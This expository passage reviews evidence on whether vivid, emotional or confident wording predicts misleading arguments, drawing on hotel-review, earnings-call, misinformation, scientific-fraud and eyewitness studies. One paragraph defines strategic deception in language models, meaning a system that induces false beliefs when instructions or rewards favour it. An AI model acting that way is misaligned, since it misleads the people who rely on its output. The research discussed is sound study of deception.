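# Evidence on Whether Vivid or Confident Style Predicts Misleading Arguments

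## What it means for style to predict a misleading argument

Researchers have studied whether the wording of an argument, as distinct from what it claims, gives a reader any evidence that the argument leads to a false belief. They include psychologists who study lying, persuasion researchers, and computer scientists who build text classifiers or study language models. People are often told to be wary of emotional or very certain language, but they are also told that confidence and concrete detail are signs that the speaker knows the subject.

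Two invented letters to a local newspaper show the difficulty. Both argue that a road bridge is unsafe for lorries.

> The Mill Road bridge is going to kill someone. From the towpath at five o'clock you can hear the rivets scream as each lorry crosses. Last March a lump of concrete as big as a suitcase smashed onto the path that children take to school. That deck will definitely fail.

> The Mill Road bridge may be unsafe for lorries. The deck seems to move somewhat under heavy loads, and some concrete possibly came loose last spring. The structure is perhaps weaker than it should be.

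The letters draw the same conclusion from the same two observations, so if the bridge is sound, both are wrong. A reader who has both letters learns nothing about the bridge by preferring one of them. But if letter writers who are wrong generally tend to write differently from those who are right, a reader who has seen only one of the letters can use its style as evidence of whether it is right.

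Published checklists do not establish whether lying is linked to a vivid, confident style or a plain, tentative one. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) lists features that earlier research tied to lying. The list includes fewer sensory words and more words like "maybe", which fit a plain, tentative style, but also more intensifiers and more words like "definitely", which fit a vivid, confident one.

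### Misleading, false and deceptive

A misleading argument leads its reader towards a false belief, whether or not its author intends it to. An argument can contain a false statement and still lead the reader to a true conclusion. If the concrete fell in April, the vivid letter contains a false statement, but if the bridge is unsafe, a reader who concludes that from the letter is right. A writer can also mislead using only true statements. Philosophers call a true statement meant to imply a falsehood a palter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of an academic who books a hotel room as "Dr.", hoping the staff will take him for a physician.

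A deceptive argument is a misleading argument whose author intends to cause a false belief or has been instructed to cause one. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. Many think nobody can, and some of them use "mislead" for the wider category that includes accidents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi correctly tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes to believe that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. If deception has to be intentional, Steffi has misled Paul without deceiving him.

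The words about instructions are meant to cover language models, because researchers dispute whether these systems have intentions. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, avoid the dispute by defining strategic deception in terms of behaviour. They call a system strategically deceptive if it can give true output when instructions or rewards favour that, and selectively induces false beliefs when they favour those. They grant that "misleading output" may be a better name for cases where a model invents a fact without responding to instructions or rewards in this way.

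These distinctions affect what the evidence shows, because most research on verbal cues concerns lying. Velutharambath and colleagues count a text as deceptive when it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not it is true. By this definition, someone who thinks the sun goes round the earth but writes the opposite to look informed is being deceptive, even though the sentence gives nobody a false belief about astronomy. A crank who sincerely believes his own false claims misleads readers without lying, so even a perfect method for detecting lies would not flag his writing.

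### Vividness, confidence and calibration

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) follows the psychologists Nisbett and Ross in defining vivid information as information that holds attention and excites the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close to the reader in sensory terms, in time or in space. In a written argument, vivid wording is concrete, sensory, narrative or emotionally striking, rather than plain or abstract. Experimenters have varied vividness by, for instance, replacing neutral information with a testimonial, statistics with a story, or a scientific diagram with a photograph.

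Expressed confidence is how certain a speaker's words or stated odds make a claim sound, whatever the speaker believes. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I think". Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and accuracy. For example, when calibrated speakers say they are 80% confident, they are right 80% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many claims, so nobody can judge a writer's calibration from a single letter.

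Unlike vividness, confidence is partly content. Suppose engineers put the chance that the deck fails in the next ten years at 5%, which is high enough to close the bridge to lorries. The vivid letter is right that the bridge is unsafe, but the word "definitely" misleads the reader about the odds. Its description of screaming rivets adds no such false claim if lorries really do make the rivets screech.

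The two letters differ in both vividness and confidence, and the vivid one also has more details that a reader could check (the hour, the month, the size of the concrete). If readers trusted one letter more, nobody could tell which of these differences was responsible. An experiment to separate the effects of vividness and confidence would also need a vivid letter full of hedges and a flat one full of certainty.

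### Persuading and predicting

A cue is any observable feature of a text that a reader might use to guess whether the text misleads. Whether a feature is a good cue is a separate question from whether it persuades, but writers on the subject often use evidence about one to answer the other.

Whether style persuades is a question about readers. Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants, that randomly assigned people to receive a vivid or plain version of a message. On average, vividness moved attitudes in the message's direction by 0.31 standard deviations, though individual experiments had found effects in both directions or no effect. These results don't show whether vividness predicts truth, because the experimenters chose the position and prepared both versions themselves, so vivid messages were no more or less likely to be true than plain ones. Similarly, if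 the newspaper's editor had written both bridge letters and tossed a coin to choose which to print, a reader who knew this should infer nothing about the truth from the printed letter's style, however much it stirred her.

To learn whether writers' style predicts misleading arguments, researchers have to collect texts as writers actually produce them, establish independently which ones mislead, and count how often the style appears in each group. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) separates this question from style's effect on the audience using psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of judgements made from uncertain signs. A cue's validity is its correlation with actual deception, and its utilisation is its correlation with observers' judgements of deception. The number of details in a statement has a validity of −.20 and a utilisation of −.37. Liars gave somewhat fewer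 details, and lack of detail was more strongly correlated with observers' judgements of deception than with actual deception. For another cue, the two correlations could have opposite signs.

The third relation is between persuasion and truth, or whether the arguments that persuade readers are more often true or false. It cannot be derived from the other two relations. Suppose vivid wording makes every argument more persuasive by the same amount, and true and false arguments are vivid equally often. Persuasive arguments will then be vivid more often than unpersuasive ones, but they will not be false more often. Or suppose false arguments are vivid more often but give weaker reasons, and the vivid wording does not make up the difference. True arguments will then be more persuasive, even though vividness persuades and is more common in false arguments. Only experiments that directly measure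 how well true and false arguments persuade readers can settle the question.

### How far a cue should move a reader

A cue is useful to the extent that it appears at different rates in misleading and honest arguments. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the cue's rate in misleading arguments by its rate in honest ones. Knowing that most misleading arguments are vivid is not enough, because honest arguments may be vivid just as often. If 80% of each kind are vivid, the ratio is 1 and vividness doesn't help tell them apart.

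Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a simple form when the belief is in odds:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10% of the arguments a reader meets are misleading, and that a cue appears in 55% of misleading arguments and 45% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.22. Among 1,000 arguments, 55 of the 100 misleading ones and 405 of the 900 honest ones would show the cue. Seeing the cue therefore raises the probability that an argument is misleading from 10% to about 12% (55 out of 460). A reader who rejected every argument with the cue would wrongly reject 405 honest ones.

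A much stronger cue might appear in 74% of misleading arguments and 26% of honest ones, a ratio of about 2.85. Seeing it would raise the probability that an argument is misleading from 10% to about 24%, so roughly three in four arguments with the cue would still be honest. If the cue were missing, the probability would fall to about 4%, compared with 8% for the weak cue.

All of these rates are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for misleading arguments. They are close to two accuracies from research on lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.2% for single verbal cues counted with dictionary software and 74.4% for trained classifiers.

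Studies of cues seldom report likelihood ratios. They more often report a standardised difference, g: the gap between the average level of the cue in misleading texts and its average level in honest ones, divided by the standard deviation. Loconte and colleagues convert g into accuracy with the formula

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula assumes as many misleading texts as honest ones. The reasoning behind it runs as follows. Let the cue follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, with the two peaks g standard deviations apart. The best rule is to cut halfway between the peaks and call everything on one side misleading. Each peak then lies g/2 from the cut, so a share Φ(g/2) of each group falls on its proper side. For g = 0.26 this gives Φ(0.13), or 55.2%. An accuracy of 74% needs a g of about 1.3, which means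 two bell curves that still overlap a good deal.

A reader can consider how strong the cue is, as well as whether it is present, because an extreme text is better evidence than a typical one. Under the same assumptions, a text x standard deviations beyond the cut has a likelihood ratio of e^(gx). With g = 0.26, a text two standard deviations beyond the cut has a ratio of about 1.7. That raises a reader's estimate of the probability that the argument is misleading from 10% to about 16%, so even a very lurid text changes the estimate little when the cue is weak.

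The formula can be applied to any standardised difference, so it is easy to misuse. Blondé and Girandola found a difference of 0.31, for which the formula gives 56%. That is how often someone could correctly guess, from a participant's attitude, whether the participant had received the vivid or the plain version. It has no bearing on how often vivid arguments are false.

### How a topic can create a cue

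A stylistic cue can have a likelihood ratio well above 1 even when the style itself has no connection with truth. Suppose a hypothetical set of 200 articles has 100 on health and 100 on celebrity gossip. Of the health articles, 10% are misleading and 20% are vivid, compared with 60% and 80% of the gossip articles. Within each topic, vivid and plain articles are equally likely to mislead.

| Articles | Vivid | Misleading among the vivid | Plain | Misleading among the plain |
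|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Gossip | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Both together | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

In the pooled set, half of the vivid articles are misleading, compared with a fifth of the plain ones. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables "emerges, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into subpopulations" (*Simpson's Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

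Vividness is a confound here, meaning a feature that appears to predict an outcome only because both depend on something else, in this case the topic. A confound can also be a feature that sways a judge but is unrelated to the outcome, as when a reader believes the plain health articles less because they are dull. Statisticians more often use the term for the common cause itself, and would call the topic the confounder.

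Vividness can still be a useful cue for a reader who doesn't know the topic. Suppose she sees a single vivid sentence and cannot tell which topic it comes from. There is an 80% chance that it comes from a gossip article, because 80 of the 100 vivid articles are gossip. Gossip articles mislead 60% of the time and health articles 10%, so she should put the probability that this article misleads at 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 50%. For a plain sentence, the same calculation gives 20%. Vividness helps her only because it is evidence of the topic, so once she knows the topic, the wording adds nothing. Readers of whole articles nearly always know the topic, but they less often know who paid for the article or what the writer stood to gain, and those factors can produce the same pattern.

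The habit misleads her if the gossip is replaced with 100 investment brochures in flat legal prose. Of these brochures, 60% mislead and 5% are vivid, again with no link between the two. In the new set of 200 texts, 20% of the vivid ones mislead, compared with 37% of the plain ones, so a reader who learned from gossip to distrust vivid writing will distrust the wrong texts. The cue can also fail when the topics and styles stay the same. If 70 of the original 200 articles still mislead, but 35 of those are about health and 35 are gossip, then vivid and plain articles mislead equally often, at 35%. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls this kind of change "confounding shift". Its test keeps the share of texts from each source and the overall share of positive labels fixed, and changes only how the labels are divided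 between the sources.

Text classifiers are vulnerable to this failure because they learn from whatever separates the training examples. Loconte and colleagues point out that the collections of fake hotel reviews lie-detection researchers have reused most often pair genuine TripAdvisor reviews with fakes written by paid crowd workers. A classifier can therefore score well by telling the two groups of writers apart. *Topics to Avoid* (2019) describes one remedy, in which one network predicts the label from an internal summary of the text and another predicts the topic from the same summary. Training favours summaries that make the label easy to predict and the topic hard to predict. On the 200 articles, such a classifier would ideally stop using vividness. It would lose the help that vividness gives on the original mix, but vividness would no longer mislead it on the brochures. The problem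 is still open, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) offers researchers tools for testing text classifiers against changes in where their texts come from.

### Three views of the bridge letters

One view is that vivid and very certain wording is a sign of falsehood, because people who lack good evidence make up for it with emotion and overstatement. On this view, such wording has a likelihood ratio above 1, so a reader should think a vivid letter in her newspaper more likely to mislead than a plain one.

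On the view that vivid or confident style is a sign of truth, people who know a subject have details to give and can safely commit themselves, so the ratio is below 1. In that case, the vivid letter deserves more trust, and it is reasonable to use the confidence heuristic, which means taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

If style is only a confound, it is related to truth or falsehood only through things like topic, source and occasion, and the ratio returns to 1 for a reader who knows those. A reader who knows who sent the bridge letters, and why, should then trust them equally, even if the vivid one persuades more of the paper's readers.

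## The case that emotional and overstated wording is a warning sign

A reader can have good reason to distrust a vivid letter calling for a bridge to be closed to lorries, even if its author isn't lying or nervous, because emphasis can substitute for evidence. A writer who has no inspection report to quote must use more emphasis, such as "definitely", to persuade as many people as a writer who has one. If this happens often, emphatic letters will come mostly from people who lack evidence, and they are more often wrong.

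The argument also needs the premise that writers with evidence have less use for emphasis, or more to lose by it, than writers without evidence. Otherwise a writer with a good report might add emphasis too, since it takes no effort to type, and good and bad reports would sound alike. The premise is plausible in some settings. An engineer who writes that a deck will "definitely" fail loses standing if it holds, while a stranger who writes to the newspaper once loses very little by being wrong. A fabricator can also make a fallen lump of concrete any size, while an honest witness has to describe the one that fell.

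The argument fits liars better than it fits people who are sincerely wrong. A crank believes he has plenty of evidence, so he sees no need to make up for a lack of it.

### How falsehood might produce emphasis

Missing evidence is only one possible cause of overstatement. Markowitz and Hancock (2014) argue in *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, their study of a fraudulent psychologist, that liars have difficulty matching how often a genre uses its typical words. Anyone who has read hotel reviews knows that guests praise hotels, but few people know how often real guests write "best". A fabricator has to guess, and will overstate if the guess is too high or understate if it is too low. This mechanism therefore predicts wording that is wrong for the genre, and emphasis only where fabricators think the genre calls for a lot of it.

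Competition for attention could have a similar effect on news. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, define moral outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They point out that outraged posts attract more likes and shares, and that people often share them to show loyalty to a group or take a moral stand, which they can do even if the story is false. A publisher who doesn't care about accuracy can therefore choose or invent whatever will provoke readers most.

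Psychological theories of lying give much less support to this view. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) takes four of them from a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij. If liars feel guilty and afraid, they should sound negative and evasive. If inventing a story is hard work, their statements should be short and general. If they are trying not to incriminate themselves, they should speak cautiously, or very smoothly when they have had time to rehearse. If they lack conviction, they should hedge. Larcker and Zakolyukina therefore expected deceptive executives to use more tentative words and fewer words of certainty, which is the opposite of overstatement. But they also expected these executives to use words like "fantastic" to sound persuasive. The two expectations are compatible only if enthusiasm and certainty are separate cues, so it matters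 which one each study measured.

### Fake hotel reviews

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) compared 400 fake hotel reviews with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of similar length, all for the same 20 popular Chicago hotels. The researchers could be sure the first set was fake because they had paid 400 crowd workers a dollar each to write one review. Each worker was given a hotel's name and website and asked to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake review that was realistic and positive.

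A fairly typical sentence from one of the fake reviews is "The rooms are BEAUTIFUL and the staff very attentive and wonderful!!" In a classifier that used only parts of speech, superlatives counted towards a review being fake. In another that used a psychological dictionary, so did positive emotion words and exclamation marks. The genuine reviews were also five-star reviews, so the fakes were more enthusiastic than even the praise of guests who gave top marks. Words of certainty were not among the strongest features of either the fake or the genuine reviews.

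Vividness did not increase with enthusiasm. Genuine reviews described the hotel's physical features more, with words such as "bathroom", "small" and "floor", while fake reviews focused on husbands, business and vacations. Words about seeing and feeling were signs of a fake review, but words about hearing and space were signs of a genuine one.

Ott and colleagues tested their classifiers on hotels absent from the training data. Parts of speech alone gave 73.0% accuracy, and the dictionary alone gave 76.8%. Combining the dictionary with individual words and pairs of words gave the best result, 89.8%. Three student volunteers who judged 160 of the reviews scored between 53% and 62%. The 89.8% should not be credited to emphasis, because the best classifier's indicators of a fake included "Chicago", "hotel", "luxury" and "my husband".

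People paid to write fake reviews for a study may also write differently from people who fake them outside one. The workers spent about eight minutes each on a hotel they didn't need to have visited. A hotel manager who writes her own fakes knows the hotel's layout and has a reason to study how real guests write. The researchers also excluded first-time reviewers from the genuine set, because they thought those reviewers were more likely to be spammers. Experienced reviewers may gush less than novices, which is the kind of difference between groups of writers that Loconte and colleagues warn about.

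The emotional cue depends on what the writers were asked to do. Earlier research had mostly associated lying with negative emotion. Ott and colleagues found the opposite, which they attribute to their writers trying to praise something. Lack of spatial detail seems to depend less on the task. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey of whether deception leaves a stylistic trace, reports that negative fake reviews also contained less spatial information than genuine ones.

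A fake review also differs from a misleading argument about a hotel. The label records whether the author was a guest, and all 20 hotels were popular, so a reader who concludes from a fake review that the hotel is good may well be right, although she is wrong about where the praise came from.

### Executives whose companies later corrected their accounts

Larcker and Zakolyukina studied executives with real money at stake. They gathered transcripts of US companies' quarterly earnings calls from September 2003 to May 2007. On these calls, a company's chief executive officer (CEO) and chief financial officer (CFO) present its results and take questions from outsiders. The researchers treated everything one executive said on one call as a single text, which gave them 17,150 texts by CEOs and 16,032 by CFOs.

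To identify deceptive calls, the researchers used later restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They tried four definitions of "deceptive". The loosest required a restatement and some sign that it was serious, such as a late filing or a change of auditor, and covered 13.6% of the CEO texts. The narrowest required an enforcement release from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and covered 1.6%.

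Deceptive CEOs used extremely positive words more often and mildly positive words less often. They also used fewer anxiety words, contrary to the idea that liars sound frightened. Deceptive CFOs used more negations and extremely negative words, but not more extremely positive ones. Both groups appealed to common knowledge more often, with phrases such as "you know", and mentioned shareholder value less often.

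The main cue for CEOs was therefore strong positive emotion, but Larcker and Zakolyukina's list of extreme words also includes words that express certainty. Besides "fantastic" and "awesome", it contains "definitely", "confident", "truly" and "unquestionably". A CEO could score high by sounding certain without sounding thrilled, so we can't tell from this result whether the cue was emotion or certainty.

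On data they had not been trained on, the models beat a random guess by 6–16%. If the upper figure means that a model correctly classifies 66% of deceptive texts and 66% of honest ones, it flags deceptive texts about 1.9 times as often as honest ones (its likelihood ratio). Under one of the intermediate definitions, which required signs of an accounting irregularity, 7.9% of the CEO texts were deceptive. Only about 14% of the texts flagged by such a model would be deceptive by that definition.

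A restatement shows that the accounts were wrong, but not that the speaker knew. Larcker and Zakolyukina assume that CEOs and CFOs knew, so if a CFO had deceived the CEO, the CEO's honest enthusiasm would count as deceptive. This weakens a claim about lying more than one about misleading arguments, since investors received a false picture either way. A harder problem is that companies that restate their accounts may differ in other ways from those that don't. Fast growth, for example, gives a CEO more to be excited about, and may also lead to accounting errors if the accounting department can't keep up.

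The researchers also tested whether the deception scores predicted stock returns. A portfolio of the companies whose CFOs scored highest earned between 4% and 11% a year less than a standard model of returns would predict. The scores for CEOs, whose deception showed up as superlatives, gave no statistically significant result.

### News from unreliable outlets

McLoughlin and colleagues analysed far more texts, with 1,063,298 links shared on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. They classified links using professional organisations' ratings of the websites, without checking each article. They counted every link to a low-quality site as misinformation and every link to a high-quality one as trustworthy news.

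On Facebook, links to the unreliable sites received more "angry" reactions than links to trustworthy ones. On Twitter, three comparisons found that the odds of a reply containing outrage were between 1.57 and 2.66 times as high for unreliable sites as for trustworthy ones. The lowest figure comes from the most careful comparison, which used links posted by the same users, so differences between audiences could not explain the gap.

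An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding likelihood ratio. Someone who thought a link had a 10% chance of leading to an unreliable site, and then saw an outraged reply, should therefore raise her estimate to about 15% at most. That estimate is also about the site rather than the story. These data label stories by their source, so an accurate football report from a disreputable site counts as misinformation, and a false story from a reputable site counts as trustworthy. McLoughlin and colleagues found that fact-checkers more often rated content from the low-quality sites false or misleading, so the label is right on average. But if those sites also run more stories about crime and scandal, outrage could reflect the choice of subject, as vividness reflected gossip in the 200 hypothetical articles.

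The cue here is the readers' emotion rather than emotional wording. Even a plainly worded report that a mayor stole from a children's hospital will make people furious.

Most evidence about the wording itself comes from health. A consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a systematic review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument and rhetoric in misinformation than in factual information, though this count doesn't show how large the differences were. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* compares collections of health texts and finds more emotional and persuasive words, especially words about fear, in false stories about COVID-19 than in factual content. However, those stories lacked obvious emotional punctuation, so looking for exclamation marks, as the hotel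 reviews suggest, would not have helped a reader spot them.

Some misleading news is plainly worded. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the headline "A doctor dies after receiving the second dose of a vaccine". The headline is accurate, but it misleads because it leaves out the cause of death and the doctor's medical history.

The theory that competition for attention makes emotional wording a warning sign also needs more support than the fact that outrage spreads. If outrage doubles the reach of true and false stories alike, the outrageous stories in a reader's feed will be false just as often as those that outlets publish. Competition for attention can strengthen the link between outrage and falsehood only if outrage helps false stories spread more than true ones, or if unreliable publishers try harder to provoke it. McLoughlin and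 colleagues found mixed evidence for the first possibility. Angry reactions predicted sharing somewhat more strongly for unreliable sites in all three Facebook studies that tested this. On Twitter, outrage made more difference for unreliable sites in two studies and for trustworthy sites in the third.

The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,475 people, using headlines that fact-checkers had rated individually. In one, participants were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, whether true or false. In the other, outrage had no significant effect on how well participants told true headlines from false ones. Because the researchers chose the mix of headlines, neither experiment could show whether false headlines usually provoke more outrage than true ones.

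### One scientist's honest and fraudulent papers

These comparisons all set one group of people or publishers against another. The papers of the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel allow a comparison within one writer's work, because he published both genuine research and research based on invented data. Three committees established fraud in 55 of his publications after reviewing his work, reanalysing data and interviewing him. Markowitz and Hancock compared 24 fraudulent papers with 25 genuine ones, using only papers in English with Stapel as first author to be reasonably sure that he had written them.

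| Words per 10,000 | Fraudulent papers | Genuine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("explicit", "precise") | 49 | 34 |
| Amplifiers ("extreme", "profoundly") | 70 | 59 |
| Diminishers ("somewhat", "merely") | 12 | 16 |
| Emotional states ("mood", "affective") | 15 | 7 |
| Adjectives | 973 | 1,018 |

Stapel used more amplifiers and fewer hedges when he had made up the data. A fraudulent paper of average length, about 7,100 words, had roughly 50 amplifiers. At the rate in his genuine papers, it would have had 42, a difference no reader would notice without counting.

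The other rows need careful interpretation. The category that Markowitz and Hancock call "certainty" is named "Detailed" in the software, and words in it such as "explicit" and "precise" may describe a procedure without expressing any confidence in the result. The emotional words were mostly terms for what the participants in Stapel's studies felt, so they are not evidence of emotional writing. Markowitz and Hancock also report that the fraudulent papers had nearly three thousand fewer adjectives in total, but that is mostly because the genuine papers contain more text. At equal length, the gap would be about 800.

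A classifier using these and several other word categories classified 35 of the 49 papers correctly, or 71.4%. It was tested on each paper after training on the other 48. With so few papers, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 58% to 82%. This way of testing may also overstate accuracy. Braud and Søgaard (2017), in *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?*, re-examined early experiments on detecting scientific fraud and concluded that leaving out one text at a time had probably led to a slight overestimate. They found no benefit from measures of linguistic complexity or of how arguments are structured, but noticed that fraudulent papers contained different types of hedging.

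Comparing Stapel with himself rules out several explanations that the other studies leave open. His native language, training and field were the same in his fraudulent and genuine papers, and Markowitz and Hancock found no difference in how often the abstracts and keywords mentioned emotion. But the fraudulent papers had fewer authors (an average of 2.00, counting Stapel, compared with 2.28), so fewer colleagues could tone down a claim. The researchers also merged each set of papers into a single file before comparing word counts, so a few papers with unusual vocabulary could account for much of a difference.

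More importantly, Stapel is one man, and his habits may be peculiar to him. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 that had not been retracted, all published between 2013 and 2025. He matched every pair by journal and year, and nearly all by topic. Two language models classified the retraction notices to identify the fraud cases, and a third settled the few cases where their classifications differed.

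The fraudulent papers were 0.28 standard deviations less positive in tone than their matches. They also used more jargon and more causal words, but they were easier to read, which Markowitz had not expected. He treats most of these features as signs of obfuscation, or writing that makes a claim harder to examine. The five obfuscation features together classified 60.7% of papers correctly, and a model with over 100 word categories reached 71.6%. The strongest predictors in the larger model were fewer words that draw distinctions (such as "but" and "without"), more words about power, more references to the past, and fewer adjectives, none of which is a measure of emotion or emphasis.

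The shortage of adjectives in Stapel's fraudulent papers also appeared in a much larger sample, where it was greater. There, fraudulent papers had fewer adjectives by about half a standard deviation. That difference alone would sort papers with roughly 60% accuracy, by the formula Φ(g/2). Markowitz takes this as evidence that people who invent results have less to describe. Adjectives are a crude measure of description, since "more" and "new" both count while a page of exact measurements might contain hardly any. The two papers in each of the 800 pairs also have different authors, so the gap could partly reflect who commits fraud, or whose fraud investigators catch.

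The best-supported evidence that overstatement is a warning sign is Stapel's use of amplifiers, because he wrote more emphatically when he had no data than when he did, in the same field. The hotel reviews and the CEOs make it less likely that he was an exception. In all three cases people overstated something they were trying to sell, and no single confound explains all the results. The fake hotel reviews were known to be fake but had different writers from the real ones, while the CEOs had real stakes but it was uncertain which of them were being deceptive. This evidence supports treating superlatives and amplifiers in promotional writing as warning signs. It doesn't support treating emotion in general as one, since the CFOs became more negative and the retracted papers were less positive than the papers they were matched with. It doesn't support suspicion of vividness either, because the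 fake reviews contained less about the rooms, and both Stapel's papers and the 800 retracted papers had fewer adjectives when the data were false.

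## The case that confidence and detail are marks of truth

The fake hotel reviews and the fraudulent papers contained little description, which fits the view that vivid, confident writing is a sign of truth. On this view, the vivid letter about the Mill Road bridge is more credible because its writer seems to have stood on the towpath and heard the lorries cross.

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University (2001), apparently describing the same work, reported that two thirds would rather hire that adviser. Price and Stone attributed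 the preference to the confidence heuristic.

The confidence heuristic leads people to the truth only if knowledge makes speakers more confident and confidence makes listeners more likely to believe them. Price and Stone tested only the second condition. They invented the advisers and made the more confident one less well calibrated, so their results can't show whether confident advisers usually know more.

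*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier mathematical model by Thomas and McFadyen, which shows when it is useful to trust the more confident speaker. In the model, two people want the same outcome but have different information about how to reach it, and they can't easily put that information into words. If each sounds as sure as the evidence warrants, and both go along with whoever sounds surer, they will act on the better evidence without having to explain it. This works for friends choosing a restaurant, but not for a customer and a used-car dealer, because the dealer gains by sounding sure whatever the state of the car.

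### Pairs who had to agree

Pulford and colleagues were the first to test both links together. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students sat on either side of a low partition with the same nine photographs of suspects. Each student also had a facial composite, a computer-made likeness of the culprit, which the partner couldn't see. One composite closely resembled the culprit's photograph, and the other didn't strongly resemble any of the nine. They talked for up to two minutes, and then each chose a face. Each student earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose differently. Every student had the good composite on eight trials and the poor one on another eight. On seven further trials both had composites of the same quality, which helped hide the pattern.

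The second experiment, with 41 pairs, used geometric shapes. Both students in a pair saw the same two shapes and had to decide which was closer in size to a target. They didn't know that their targets differed slightly. One student's target was close in size to one of the shapes, while the other's was midway between them. The third experiment used the same shapes with 39 pairs, some talking face to face and others typing messages from separate rooms.

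| Outcome when one partner had better evidence | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, spoken or typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the target | 60.9% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Both chose the same wrong answer | 31.9% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| They chose differently | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.6% |

We can judge these figures by comparing them with what the students would have done without talking. In a pilot study, people working alone picked the culprit 73% of the time from a good composite and 7% of the time from a poor one. If partners had chosen independently, both would therefore have picked the culprit on only about 5% of trials (0.73 × 0.07). If they had always followed the better-informed partner, both would have been right on about 73%. The actual figure was 61%, which is much closer to full deference. For the shapes, the same calculation gives 48% for independent choice and about 90% for full deference, and the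 actual figure was 86%.

There is good evidence that knowledge raises confidence, though the main experiments measured confidence awkwardly. Students rated theirs from 0 to 100 only after they had talked and chosen, because the researchers didn't want to anchor them to an early answer. By then the student with poor evidence had usually heard from a surer partner. For faces, the average rating was 70 with good evidence and 57 with poor evidence. For shapes, in the second experiment, the averages were 84 and 68. In the pilot study, which gives a cleaner comparison, people who chose the culprit from a good composite averaged 71, while those who chose an innocent face from a poor one averaged 38. But when the evidence was useless, confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Among people whose target shape was midway between the others, those who guessed wrong were slightly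 more confident (76) than those who guessed right (72).

It is less clear that confidence persuaded the partners. The researchers varied the students' evidence, not how confident they sounded, and a student with a good composite could also give reasons, such as the length of the suspect's ears. There is much less to say about shapes, which is partly why Pulford and colleagues switched to them. In the third experiment, conversations were very short, and the typed ones usually didn't mention confidence. The better-informed student suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. Students who more often suggested an answer first also persuaded their partners more often, even when their own evidence was weak. The partners may have been responding to speed, which readers can't observe in a printed letter.

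Sometimes the less informed student prevailed. In the third experiment, students with dominant personalities and low openness to experience were more persuasive than others when they had weak evidence. In the face experiment, students agreed on an innocent person in nearly a third of trials. Pulford and colleagues count these as wins for the student with the poor composite. That probably overstates how often the less informed student prevailed, since people with a good composite also chose the wrong face in over a quarter of the pilot trials, and some will have persuaded their partners to do the same.

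Another limit is that each student had good evidence on some trials and poor evidence on others, so the results show only that the same person is surer when they know more. Someone comparing letters from two strangers needs to know whether people who sound sure know more than people who sound hesitant, which the results don't show.

### Confident eyewitnesses

Research on eyewitnesses comes closer, because it compares statements by different people. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reanalysed experiments in which people watched a mock crime and then tried to pick the culprit from a lineup. A proper lineup contains one suspect, who may or may not be the culprit, and several "fillers", people known to be innocent. In the fifteen experiments that measured confidence on a comparable scale, witnesses who picked the suspect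 with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, and at least 94.2% of the time in every experiment. Those who picked the suspect with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time.

The lineup itself deserves some of the credit for the 97.1%. The figure covers only witnesses who picked the suspect, so a witness who confidently picks a filler doesn't lower it. Some experiments had reported only a stricter score that counted fillers as errors, and Wixted and Wells converted it with the formula

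a₂ = o / (o + 1/n), where o = a₁ / (1 − a₁)

Here a₁ is the stricter score, n is the number of faces and a₂ is the accuracy of suspect identifications. When the culprit is absent from a fair lineup, a mistaken witness picks the innocent suspect only one time in n. The police know that the fillers are innocent, so they can discard the other errors. With six faces, a stricter score of 85% becomes a suspect identification accuracy of 97%. Nobody screens letters to a newspaper this way, so if confident letter writers were as reliable as confident witnesses, the 85% would be the better guide to how often they are right.

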